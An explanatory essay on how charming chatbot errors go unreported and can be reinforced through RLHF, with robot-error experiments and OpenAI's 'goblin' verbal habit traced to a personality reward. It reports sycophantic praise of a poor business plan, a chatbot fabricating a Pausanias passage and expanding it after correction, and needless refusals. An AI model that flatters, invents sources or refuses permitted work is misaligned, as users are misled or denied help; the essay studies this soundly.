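# When users find AI errors charming: which failures go unreported and uncorrected

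## How a user's reaction to a mistake reaches the developers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a person types. They sometimes state false facts, refuse harmless requests, miscount letters or fall into a verbal habit. Developers learn of some of these mistakes from users, who click rating buttons, write complaints or argue with the chatbot. Developers then use part of this feedback in training as evidence of what a good answer looks like. Whether a mistake annoys or amuses a user can therefore affect whether anyone corrects it. A charming error is a mistake or oddity that the user notices and enjoys.

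On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) asked the model how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". GPT-5 answered three. He objected, GPT-5 patiently defended its count, and he gave up after one last rebuttal. He posted the exchange on his website, remarking that he had known PhDs with the same commitment to a position and that "the lad has the makings of a fine philosopher". When readers suggested rewording the question to get the right answer, he was not interested.

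Healy's post doesn't mention clicking either thumb under the answer. If he clicked neither, OpenAI's ratings contain no record of the miscount, and if he clicked thumbs-up because it was funny, they show a satisfied user. But the post was public, and it led other people to try the question (one of his students got the correct answer). Healy was amused, but in an update he also objected to companies that sell a product as a PhD-level expert and then blame the user when it fails at something trivial.

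### The routes by which errors come to light

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest way to report a reaction, but few users give one, and it doesn't record their reason. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Some chatbots also show two answers side by side and ask which is better. The comparison is often unreliable. For example, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT offered him in which the two answers had nearly the same content.

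Before a full release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of other users. The test combines many users' reactions without correcting them, so if users reward a certain kind of mistake, the version that makes more of it may look better.

Users also give implicit feedback, which is approval or complaint that developers infer from what the user types next rather than from a click. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted it into five kinds: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the correction, and asking for something the answer left out. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and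 little of it was praise. The model they used to detect feedback automatically in whole conversations caught only 36% of the messages that contained any.

Laughter is not one of the five kinds. A typed "haha" after a wrong answer could count as praise, a complaint or nothing. Maraev, Bernardy and Howes (2021), in *Non-humorous use of laughter in spoken dialogue systems*, point out that people laugh from pleasure, but also from embarrassment, to soften an awkward moment or to mark irony. In one of their examples, a man asks a virtual assistant called Diana what money is, Diana replies that it is Diana, a virtual interlocutor, and the audience laughs. They propose that a system treat laughter at an irrelevant reply as negative feedback. That seems right for Diana, but the system would have to recognise that its reply was irrelevant, which it has just failed to do.

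Users make many of their complaints only to the chatbot. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 conversations in which users kept returning to an error they had spotted. The title quotes one of these users, who wrote it after a series of dead links to a laptop maker's website. Such a message helps the developer only if a person or program later reviews the logs.

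Reports that users write for other people contain more detail. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks that chatbot users report, placed 58% of those risks under validity and reliability, a category that includes invented facts, inconsistent performance and misread requests. One Claude user, for instance, complained that the chatbot could not work out the purpose of a request and left the user to supply all the context. Such reports show which mistakes bother people enough to write about, but not how often those mistakes occur. Mistakes that people enjoyed may be missing or may appear elsewhere as jokes.

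Developers also look for errors themselves. OpenAI scores each new model on fixed sets of test questions, and experienced staff talk to it in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". For its most advanced models and risky new products, it adds red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately search for failures. These checks can catch errors that don't annoy users, but only if someone thought to test for them or a tester notices them and takes them seriously.

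### How ratings become training

Feedback can do more than alert a developer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it helps to shape the next model directly.

Developers use preference data, which records which of two or more answers people chose or rated higher. Much of it comes from paid workers who follow written instructions, and some from ordinary users. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. He also warns that the finished model can pick up the habits of the people choosing, such as favoring long or flattering answers.

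Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and gives it a single number. The usual method, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives step by step, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

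In words, the chance that A wins depends only on how far its score lies above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training runs the formula backwards: it starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until they make those choices as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to reduce is

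loss = −log(P(chosen preferred to rejected))

This is small (0.13) when the chosen answer already leads by two points and large (2.13) when it trails by two.

Suppose 60% of people pick a funny wrong answer over a dull correct one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing, so someone who was fooled moves the score as much as someone who was entertained.

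In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The number β sets how much drift the developer will accept. Without the penalty, the chatbot might produce strange text that happens to score well.

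Developers can train a reward model on thumbs and emoji, even though these reactions rate single answers rather than compare pairs. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can leave on a message from the company's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and trained a model to predict the label. Correct and wrong answers without a heart therefore got the same label. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom leave a heart on a refusal.

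Meta's team then trained chatbots with this score as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. Pushing the method too far produced chatbots that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". The experiment shows that a tiny share of affectionate clicks is enough to change how a chatbot talks, but it measured liking and rating, and the hearts were for warm conversation rather than funny mistakes.

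Most developers combine such signals with others, so each counts for less. OpenAI describes using separately weighted rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. A charming error that users reward can still lose points under the other rewards. How much training encourages the error depends on the weights and on whether any of the other rewards covers that kind of mistake.

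### The chain from error to fix

Correcting a chatbot's mistake takes several steps, and the process can fail at any of them. A user has to notice the mistake, be bothered by it and report it. The developer then has to consider the report important enough to act on and find a change that works.

Users can notice an error without reporting it, even when nothing about it is funny. One user in Erdal's thesis asked for passages about the laurels of Olympic athletes and received a quotation from the Greek writer Pausanias, with a link. The user opened the link and found a description of temple sculptures. When the user pointed this out, the chatbot apologised and gave the same quotation at greater length. The user, who now had the real text on screen, asked for the full text of the section, got a still longer version of the invented passage, and left without replying. The user had caught the error,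 checked it and tested the chatbot on it, but the conversation ends with a request that looks like any other. Erdal chose conversations in which users pursued an error over several messages, so the thesis would not include people who gave up at once and cannot show how common such exits are.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) suggests that automatic grading may miss problems that users don't report. The researchers took answers that real users had complained about and had models revise them, once with the complaint in view and once without. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, while a small model fixed it in 26% without and 53% with. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked a strong model which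 revision was better. It chose the successful revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

Those two figures need some caution because, on the real complaints, the researchers' automatic test of whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human checkers. On errors the researchers had planted, where agreement was good, the judge did better, at 55% and 81%. It still often failed to choose the corrected answer, and it tended to be weaker on errors that models could not fix unaided, where a missing complaint matters most.

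A user who notices a wrong answer but finds it delightful may not mind it, and so may not report it. The user may even click thumbs-up because it was funny, which is worse for the developer than no feedback because the error is then recorded as a success. Other users share the error publicly. When people asked ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, it ran through dozens of other emojis, corrected itself repeatedly, and in one case broke off with "stop brain". Users posted the replies, and Futurism, a technology news site, reported on them. Its staff also put the question to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which failed in much the same way. This is strong evidence that users noticed the error and reported it publicly, but it does not show whether either company changed anything as a result.

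### Charming, flattering and unnoticed errors

Two other kinds of mistake also escape the thumbs-down and are easily confused with charming errors. A flattering error is a wrong or harmful answer that pleases the user through agreement or praise, and that the user does not see as a mistake. For example, a person shows a chatbot a poor business plan, reads that it is brilliant and clicks thumbs-up. The tendency to please users in this way, at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, is called sycophancy. An unnoticed error is one the user does not detect, such as a wrong date in an otherwise useful summary, so the user rates the answer as if it were good.

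In practice, these errors differ in what the user could tell the developer if asked. Healy knew how many b's there are in "blueberry" and could have said exactly what was wrong with the answer. The owner of the business plan and the reader of the summary would both say that nothing was wrong. Some cases fall in between, because a person may half suspect that the praise is overdone and enjoy it anyway.

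An invented example shows how much these differences matter when a developer sees only totals. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 errors of each of three kinds. Users notice 90% of the charming errors, and give 0.2% of those they notice a thumbs-down and 0.6% a thumbs-up. They notice every needless refusal, and give 3% a thumbs-down and 0.1% a thumbs-up. They notice only 5% of the plausible false facts, and give 3% of those they notice a thumbs-down. They give a thumbs-up to 0.6% of the false facts they miss. The positivity rate in the last column is the share of all thumbs clicks that are thumbs-up.

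| Error class (invented figures) | Errors | Errors users notice | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming error | 10,000 | 9,000 | 18 | 54 | 75% |
| Needless refusal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| Plausible false fact | 10,000 | 500 | 15 | 57 | 79% |

Refusals, charming errors and false facts are equally common, but refusals account for 300 of the 333 thumbs-downs. A team that set its priorities by the number of complaints would spend nine tenths of its effort on refusals. Charming errors and false facts each get 72 clicks, mostly favourable, so nobody could tell from the totals that users enjoyed the charming errors but didn't notice the false facts.

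The two kinds of error need different remedies, however. If users minded charming errors as much as the false facts they catch, the 18 thumbs-downs would become 270. False facts often go unnoticed, and thumbs-downs for them would rise from 15 to 300 if users caught every one. Reading the conversations might expose the charming errors, since people who are laughing often say so. It would reveal few of the false facts, because users who missed them thanked the chatbot and left. To find those, someone has to check the answers against a reliable source.

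In an A/B test, a new version that made more charming errors could look like an improvement, because extra clicks that are 75% favourable raise the positivity rate of any product below 75%.

The table doesn't account for users sharing errors online. Any user who noticed one of the 9,000 charming errors might post it, and a single popular post may reach the developer sooner than 18 thumbs-downs scattered through a log. Users can't share the 9,500 false facts in this way because they didn't notice them.

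## Experiments with faulty robots and cute assistants

Researchers have long tested whether a mistake can make people like whoever made it more. Most of the relevant experiments used robots, which researchers can program to stall, interrupt or fumble at a chosen moment, and most predate ChatGPT. They provide good evidence about whether people notice errors and how much they like whoever made them, but much less about whether people report the errors, though a few offer hints.

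### The pratfall effect

In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966), students listened to a recording of a human candidate for a quiz team. The candidate was either brilliant or mediocre, and in some versions spilled coffee. The blunder made the brilliant candidate more attractive and tended to make the mediocre one less so. Aronson and colleagues had predicted both results. They reasoned that a superior person may seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a blunder makes such a person seem less distant.

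The pratfall effect therefore depends on already seeming competent, and a blunder hurts anyone who doesn't. The spill also had nothing to do with the quiz, so it gave listeners no reason to doubt the candidate's answers. Many chatbot errors, however, are in the answer itself. GPT-5 had a reputation for competence, since companies were selling such models as experts, but when Kieran Healy asked it about the letters in "blueberry", it miscounted them.

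### A robot with eight planned mistakes

*To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) tested for the same effect with a robot at the University of Salzburg. The 45 participants were mostly students with no experience of robots. Each stood in front of NAO, a small humanoid robot on a desk, which a researcher operated from behind a bookshelf. NAO asked ten questions about robots and then set ten building tasks with LEGO bricks. The two parts together took about twelve minutes.

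The robot, NAO, made no mistakes with 24 people and eight with each of the other 21, four in each part. Half of the mistakes broke the rules of conversation. NAO fell silent for 15 seconds, or began talking two and a half seconds into someone's answer. It also told people to throw three blocks on the floor. The other half looked like technical faults. NAO stopped in the middle of the word "interacted", repeated one question six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", and asked for a LEGO picture that it then failed to grasp.

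Afterwards everyone rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5. The faulty robot scored 4.30 for likability and the flawless one 3.93, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.044) of medium size (r = 0.30). Their intelligence scores were almost the same, at 3.33 and 3.23, even though the faulty robot made eight mistakes in twelve minutes. Mirnig and colleagues suggest the scores may have been similar because none of the errors affected how well anybody did a task.

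People noticed the errors. The researchers had usable video of 19 people in the error group, each of whom encountered all eight errors. Participants visibly reacted to the robot on 122 of those 152 occasions. The most common reactions were shifts of gaze (69), followed by smiles and laughter (59). People spoke to the robot about what was happening, or asked it something, only 29 times.

When NAO told people to throw blocks on the floor, they laughed and glanced about, which Mirnig and colleagues interpreted as slight discomfort. Seventeen of the 19 still threw the blocks, and the other two bent down and placed them on the floor. People were also patient when NAO's grasp failed, repeating the command "grasp!" about four times on average.

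The experiment came closest to measuring complaints in its closing interview. A researcher first asked whether people had noticed anything special. Of the 21 who had met the faulty robot, 12 mentioned its mistakes. When asked what they would change, 7 wanted the faulty behaviour fixed. When the researcher finally asked what they had thought of the mistakes, 10 expressed positive feelings and 7 negative ones. One person found it reassuring that the robot wasn't perfect, because perfection would have been too human. Another had thought the mistake was their own.

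A third of the people who encountered eight faults in twelve minutes (7 of 21) asked for a repair when a researcher invited suggestions. The experiment had no comparison group with equally frequent but less amusing faults, so any set of harmless errors might produce the same figure. The participants were also answering a prompt, whereas chatbot users have to decide to complain without one.

### How much weight the result can bear

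The likability result is weaker than its frequent citation might suggest. The statistical test Mirnig and colleagues used compares every person in one group with every person in the other, which gives 504 pairs for groups of 21 and 24. They reported a figure of 340, which means the person who had met the faulty robot gave the higher rating in about 67% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the errors had made no difference, we would expect 50%.

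The measured difference in average rating was 0.37 points, with a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.73, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice as large. The researchers tested three hypotheses about ratings. A common correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the likability result would not meet. In its favour, they had stated the hypothesis in advance and the result went in the direction they expected.

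It is less clear that the Salzburg experiment found the pratfall effect. The paper describes its finding as confirming the effect, but according to the 1966 explanation, a blunder makes someone more likable by making them seem more human. The faulty robot scored lower for humanlikeness than the flawless one, 1.97 against 2.33, although the difference was not significant. The experiment also did not include a robot that people already thought mediocre, and the original effect reversed for mediocre people.

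Nicole Mirnig gave another explanation to Digital Trends, a technology news site. She assumed that a robot's mistakes make people feel closer to technology and less inferior to it. The experiment didn't measure these feelings, but her explanation would fit the lack of any change in humanlikeness, since a person can feel less inferior to a machine that still looks like a machine. Novelty may also have helped. Mirnig and colleagues acknowledge that people meeting their first robot were probably captivated, and that their patience might wear off with time.

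### Liking the robot and rating its work

*Errare humanum est* (Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues, 2016) had people compete against a robot at reasoning and memory. According to Mirnig and colleagues' summary, people enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but they judged the faulty robot less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, and they performed worse themselves. They may have enjoyed it more because the robot was an opponent, and an opponent's mistakes are welcome in a way that an assistant's are not.

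In an earlier experiment at Bielefeld University, which Mirnig and colleagues count as a case of the same effect, 62 people unpacked nine kitchen items while a humanoid robot assistant told them where to put each one. With one group, the robot only spoke. With a second, it also made matching gestures. With a third, about half of its gestures contradicted its words. For example, it might say "put it up there" while pointing down.

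The group with contradictory gestures misplaced or gave up on 11% of the items, compared with just under 3% in the other two groups. But they rated their robot the most likable, at 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for the robot with matching gestures and 3.69 for the one that only spoke. They were also the most keen to live with it. Some told the experimenter that the robot was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them. They rated their own competence lower than the other groups did, so they seem to have taken some of the blame for the mix-ups.

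The robot with contradictory gestures was significantly more likable than the robot that stood still, but its lead over the robot with correct gestures, the more important comparison, could have been due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that people like a robot that moves, and still like it when its errors quadruple their own mistakes, than that errors make a robot more likable.

Calling a faulty robot "cheeky" treats its fault as mischief. Something similar happened in a study of rock-paper-scissors that Mirnig and colleagues also summarise. Players assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it announced a different hand from the one it had shown, but thought it was deliberately cheating when it changed its hand after seeing theirs. Cheating made people more engaged with the robot. A user who notices a machine's behaviour but thinks it is playing a trick may have no reason to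 report a bug.

In other studies, errors were clearly damaging. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues ran an online survey with 317 people for *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010). Each person watched a short video of a robot, then read an illustrated story about Chris, who has injured a knee and asks the robot for a can of Coke. In one version the robot brings Coke. In another it brings Sprite, Chris points out the mistake, and the robot says "OK." The ratings, all out of 5, were as follows:

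| What people rated | Robot brings Coke | Robot brings Sprite |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| Chris's likely satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.16 |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 4.61 | 2.58 |
| The robot's competence | 4.01 | 3.01 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.81 | 2.86 |
| The robot's politeness | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.34 | 3.41 |

Every measure fell except liking, which didn't change even though the same people trusted the robot less and thought Chris would be dissatisfied. The error would not have shown up in a survey whose only question was "Do you like the robot?"

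Brooks, Begum and Yanco (2016), in *Analysis of Reactions Towards Failures and Recovery Strategies for Autonomous Robots*, also found that errors lowered ratings in an online survey. According to Mirnig and colleagues, respondents rated whether the robot was satisfying, pleasing, dependable, competent, trustworthy and risky to use, among other things. Most of these questions concern how well a machine does its work, whereas the scale on which ratings changed in Salzburg measured affection.

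Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments therefore comes from differences in what researchers asked. Errors did not lower ratings of affection or enjoyment, and sometimes raised them, but they usually lowered ratings of competence, trust or satisfaction. The exception is the intelligence rating in Salzburg, which did not change. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer could mean that the user enjoyed the exchange or that they thought the chatbot was competent.

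### Severity and personal cost

The remaining differences seem to depend more on whether anyone loses out because of the error than on how serious it is. Severity can't explain the fall in Lee and colleagues' survey, where the error was minor. Chris wanted a Coke and got the wrong soft drink. In Salzburg nobody needed the LEGO tower, and in Bielefeld the misplaced bowls belonged to an imaginary friend, so people could enjoy those errors without losing anything.

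The people who answered the survey about Chris also lost nothing. They were imagining someone else's disappointment, and the researchers caution that reactions to a real service may differ. Someone who received the Sprite might be more annoyed than the survey suggests, or might be amused and drink it. The laboratory studies used real encounters, but with invented stakes.

More severe failures make recovery harder. Correia and colleagues (2018) had a robot fail during a task it shared with people, and varied whether the failure compromised the task. People saw the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy. A justification from the robot reduced the loss of trust, but only when the consequence was less severe. Brooks and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of a recovery strategy depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk.

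How users react to an error also depends on the machine's purpose. *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* (Cameron, de Saille and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work and gives the example of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owner might take an occasional error for play or for a sign of a naive and quirky personality. People respond very differently to errors that endanger someone. A general chatbot has no single purpose. The same program writes limericks and answers questions about medicines, so a habit that users find endearing in the limericks can also appear in the medical answers.

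Most research on dangerous errors has relied on hypothetical cases, so little was known about how people react when such errors happen in front of them. For *Interaction needs and opportunities for failing robots*, researchers therefore had people watch a real robot pack groceries and appear to damage property or threaten harm.

Even a serious error may change users' opinions without changing their behaviour. Mirnig and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which a robot guided people out of danger. After its first error, people thought much less of the robot, but this didn't affect whether they followed it the next time. If users can distrust a robot and still follow it, steady use of a chatbot is weak evidence that its errors don't matter to them.

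### Cuteness and apologies

Even when an error isn't charming in itself, designers can make the whole machine appealing and hope that users will overlook the error. Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, found that customers were more tolerant of a service failure when the assistant was cute. Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Robots at Work*, found that people were more forgiving of service robots they thought of as having feelings.

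Tolerance is more closely related to reporting than liking is, because a tolerant customer has noticed the failure and minds it less, which should mean fewer complaints. But a customer can forgive the assistant and still mention the problem to the staff, so we can't infer from tolerance alone how many failures go unreported.

An appealing robot doesn't always get this protection. Lee and colleagues used two robots in their survey. Snackbot has a head and a mouth made of lights, while HERB is a mechanical arm on a wheeled base. Before reading about the drink, people found Snackbot more humanlike and liked it more. The mistake hurt both robots' ratings about equally. If general appeal were enough to excuse an error, Snackbot's ratings should have fallen less, although being humanlike is not the same as being cute.

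A robot's response to its error has more consistent effects. When the Snackbot or HERB in the story apologised, liking was 3.72, compared with 3.40 when the robot offered nothing. Chris's rated willingness to use the service again rose from 2.66 to 3.06, even though Chris still had the wrong drink. A warning beforehand that Coke might be hard to tell from other sodas also raised liking, from 3.28 to 3.61, but barely changed willingness to use the service again.

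Cameron and colleagues showed 326 people a mobile guide robot that had made an error, and compared an apology with a response that identified the mistake and explained how the robot would correct it. People considered the robot more capable when it gave the explanation, but they liked it more when it only apologised, and only the apology increased their intention to use it. A company that chose between these two versions by intended use would pick the one that apologised.

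A sad face can have a similar effect. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported on an experiment with BERT2, a humanoid assistant that could apologise for its errors and look unhappy about them. Most users preferred it to a robot that made fewer mistakes, even though the task took 50% longer with BERT2. The report suggests that the expression reassured people that the robot "knew" it had made a mistake.

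A chatbot can offer the same reassurance without fixing the error. In Erdal's thesis, a chatbot that had invented a passage from Pausanias apologised and then invented more of it. An apology makes it look as though someone already knows about the error and will deal with it, which may discourage users from reporting it elsewhere. None of these experiments on apologies measured whether it does.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) moved the question to chatbots in *Who's Sorry Now*, comparing different kinds of error. They showed 162 online workers three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist. In the third, it gives the wrong time for a reservation,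 apparently because it confused time zones.

Workers then chose between pairs of apologies. One kind only said sorry, another acknowledged the harm, and a third explained how the error happened. Workers generally preferred explanations, but for the biased career advice they favoured the apology that acknowledged its emotional impact. They had no clear preference for the invented article, although they thought the error serious. Ashktorab and colleagues interpret this lack of preference as uncertainty.

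These results concern which apology people prefer, so they can't rank the errors by how readily users forgive them. They also can't show which errors users would report, because the researchers had Alice click a dislike emoji and say what is wrong in every conversation. Outside the experiment, users usually don't give this feedback.

### What people do about faults they tolerate

Outside the laboratory, people often deal with a machine's faults themselves. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) cites research showing that owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, have to tidy the floor first because the robot can't get around certain objects. When an owner notices this limitation and solves it by picking up the socks, the manufacturer sees a vacuum cleaner that works.

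Affection may make this easier, but it isn't needed. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) cites a study by Sung and colleagues (2007) of what people wrote about their Roombas. Of 760 messages, 572 contained no description of intimacy with the robot, while the remaining quarter or so expressed some attachment. Many owners evidently see the machine as an appliance, but they still have to clear the floor for it.

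Muravyov and Cila describe studies of social robots in care homes, such as Pepper and the robotic seal PARO, in which staff reset the machines, explained their malfunctions and calmed confused residents. They object that phrases such as "tolerance to failure" may hide how much work falls on users, especially caregivers, whose patience and emotional effort designers rarely take into account. The same criticism applies to assuming that users who don't report errors find them charming. A care worker who repeatedly resets a robot without filing a report may be fond of it, or may not have time to write one.

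People can find a machine's behaviour wrong and go along with it anyway, as the LEGO throwers did. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues tested this with a home companion robot that made unusual requests, such as asking people to throw someone else's post in the bin. People judged the faulty version less trustworthy and less reliable but, according to Mirnig and colleagues, still complied with odd requests if the result could be undone. Politeness, curiosity or the presence of an experimenter might explain this, and any of these could also keep people from complaining about an error they don't find charming.

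Amusement can also make faults public. Muravyov and Cila begin with videos of robots collapsing or struggling with doors, which people share widely because they are funny, so millions of viewers know about failures that would otherwise have stayed in a laboratory. When the company Starship put delivery robots on American university campuses, students played pranks on them and talked about them as if they were people. Students also started a petition against the robots, so amusement evidently didn't prevent complaints.

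Both the videos and the petition depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and so do the experiments. Muravyov and Cila mention a study of error severity in which researchers excluded four participants who might not have noticed the robot's failure. Ashktorab and colleagues chose only errors that a user could plausibly detect, and deliberately left out flattery. These choices make sense in experiments about reactions to errors, but they mean that this research is about charming and annoying errors, and that flattering and unnoticed ones were mostly removed before anyone gave a rating.

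## ChatGPT's goblins: a verbal habit that seemed harmless

The robots in these experiments made their mistakes within a few minutes, in front of one person at a time, whereas ChatGPT's goblins appeared over several months of ordinary use. From late 2025 the chatbot increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, whatever the topic. When a writer was using it to build a presentation, it described converting PowerPoint slides to Keynote, Apple's equivalent, as "not magic, just a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". He collected this and seven similar phrases in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

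Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. Identifying one takes repeated observations, either in comparable contexts or within a long conversation. Rating buttons are poorly suited to catching tics because each rating applies to a single answer, and a single answer with a goblin in it may deserve a thumbs-up. The fault only becomes visible to someone who reads many such answers.

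### How OpenAI found the goblins

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for particular verbal habits. No test score had fallen sharply and no training measurement had jumped. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

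Users complained about tone, and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone outside the company objecting to goblins at this stage. Someone counted the words because an employee had noticed them while the company was looking into something else.

The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often goblins appeared before it, and one person may hardly notice a 175% rise in something rare. If goblins had appeared in one answer in 1,000 (an invented figure), someone who read ten answers a day would have seen a goblin mentioned about every 100 days before the increase and every 36 days after it.

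A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of creatures were especially common in responses to people who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy's system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message, included directions to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly, and began to suspect the personality training.

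The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't show whether the word "goblin" or a playful style raised them, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The habit could spread in either case, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with whatever words they contain.

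### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

A slight preference for a word can have a large effect. How large depends on β, the weight of the drift penalty in the training objective given earlier. Take two answers that differ only in that one mentions a goblin, and suppose that one scores d points higher. If the developer uses the standard measure of drift (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and training reaches the best possible balance, then

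new odds of the goblin answer = old odds × exp(d / β)

Here the odds are the probability of the goblin answer divided by the probability of the plain one. If d equals β, the odds are multiplied by 2.7, which is close to a 175% increase. With β at 0.1, that would take a lead of only a tenth of a point. If the next model started from this one and went through the same training, its odds would be 7.4 times the original. OpenAI has published neither d nor β, and real training combines several rewards and doesn't reach the ideal balance, so the formula only illustrates how a small lead in reward can make a word much more common.

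OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading anyway, it tracked goblin mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Hypothetically, goblins might go from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. Both rates would double, but mentions would still be 80 times as common with the prompt, so the habit could have spread to the whole model even though it was heavily concentrated in Nerdy.

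OpenAI describes a loop that could reinforce the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers mention a creature, so the model writes more such answers during training. Developers then reuse some of its answers in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this makes the model even more likely to mention creatures. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

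Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the share of answers in which a pattern occurs separately from the share in which it occurs without good reason. For frogs, a computer can calculate the first share by searching for the word, but a person has to read the answers to calculate the second, because some mention frogs for a good reason, as in a biology lesson.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used goblins to test when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example, then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. The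 habit was mostly confined to the training prompt when that prompt was Playful Mentor, the one most similar to Nerdy, where the gap was 61.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt that leaves the model close to this default changes the default too. To test this, they compared the model's internal activity under different prompts before training. The further a prompt moved the model from its default, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt (the correlation, averaged over goblins and three other behaviours, was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another).

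Goblins learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly with Nerdy, on that evidence alone. But the researchers also trained models on goblins in two stages, first under the default prompt and then under a different one. The gap after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. This may help explain OpenAI's result, since goblins in general fine-tuning data could have had the same effect as the first stage. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers taught the word by example, whereas OpenAI's models first picked it up from a reward.

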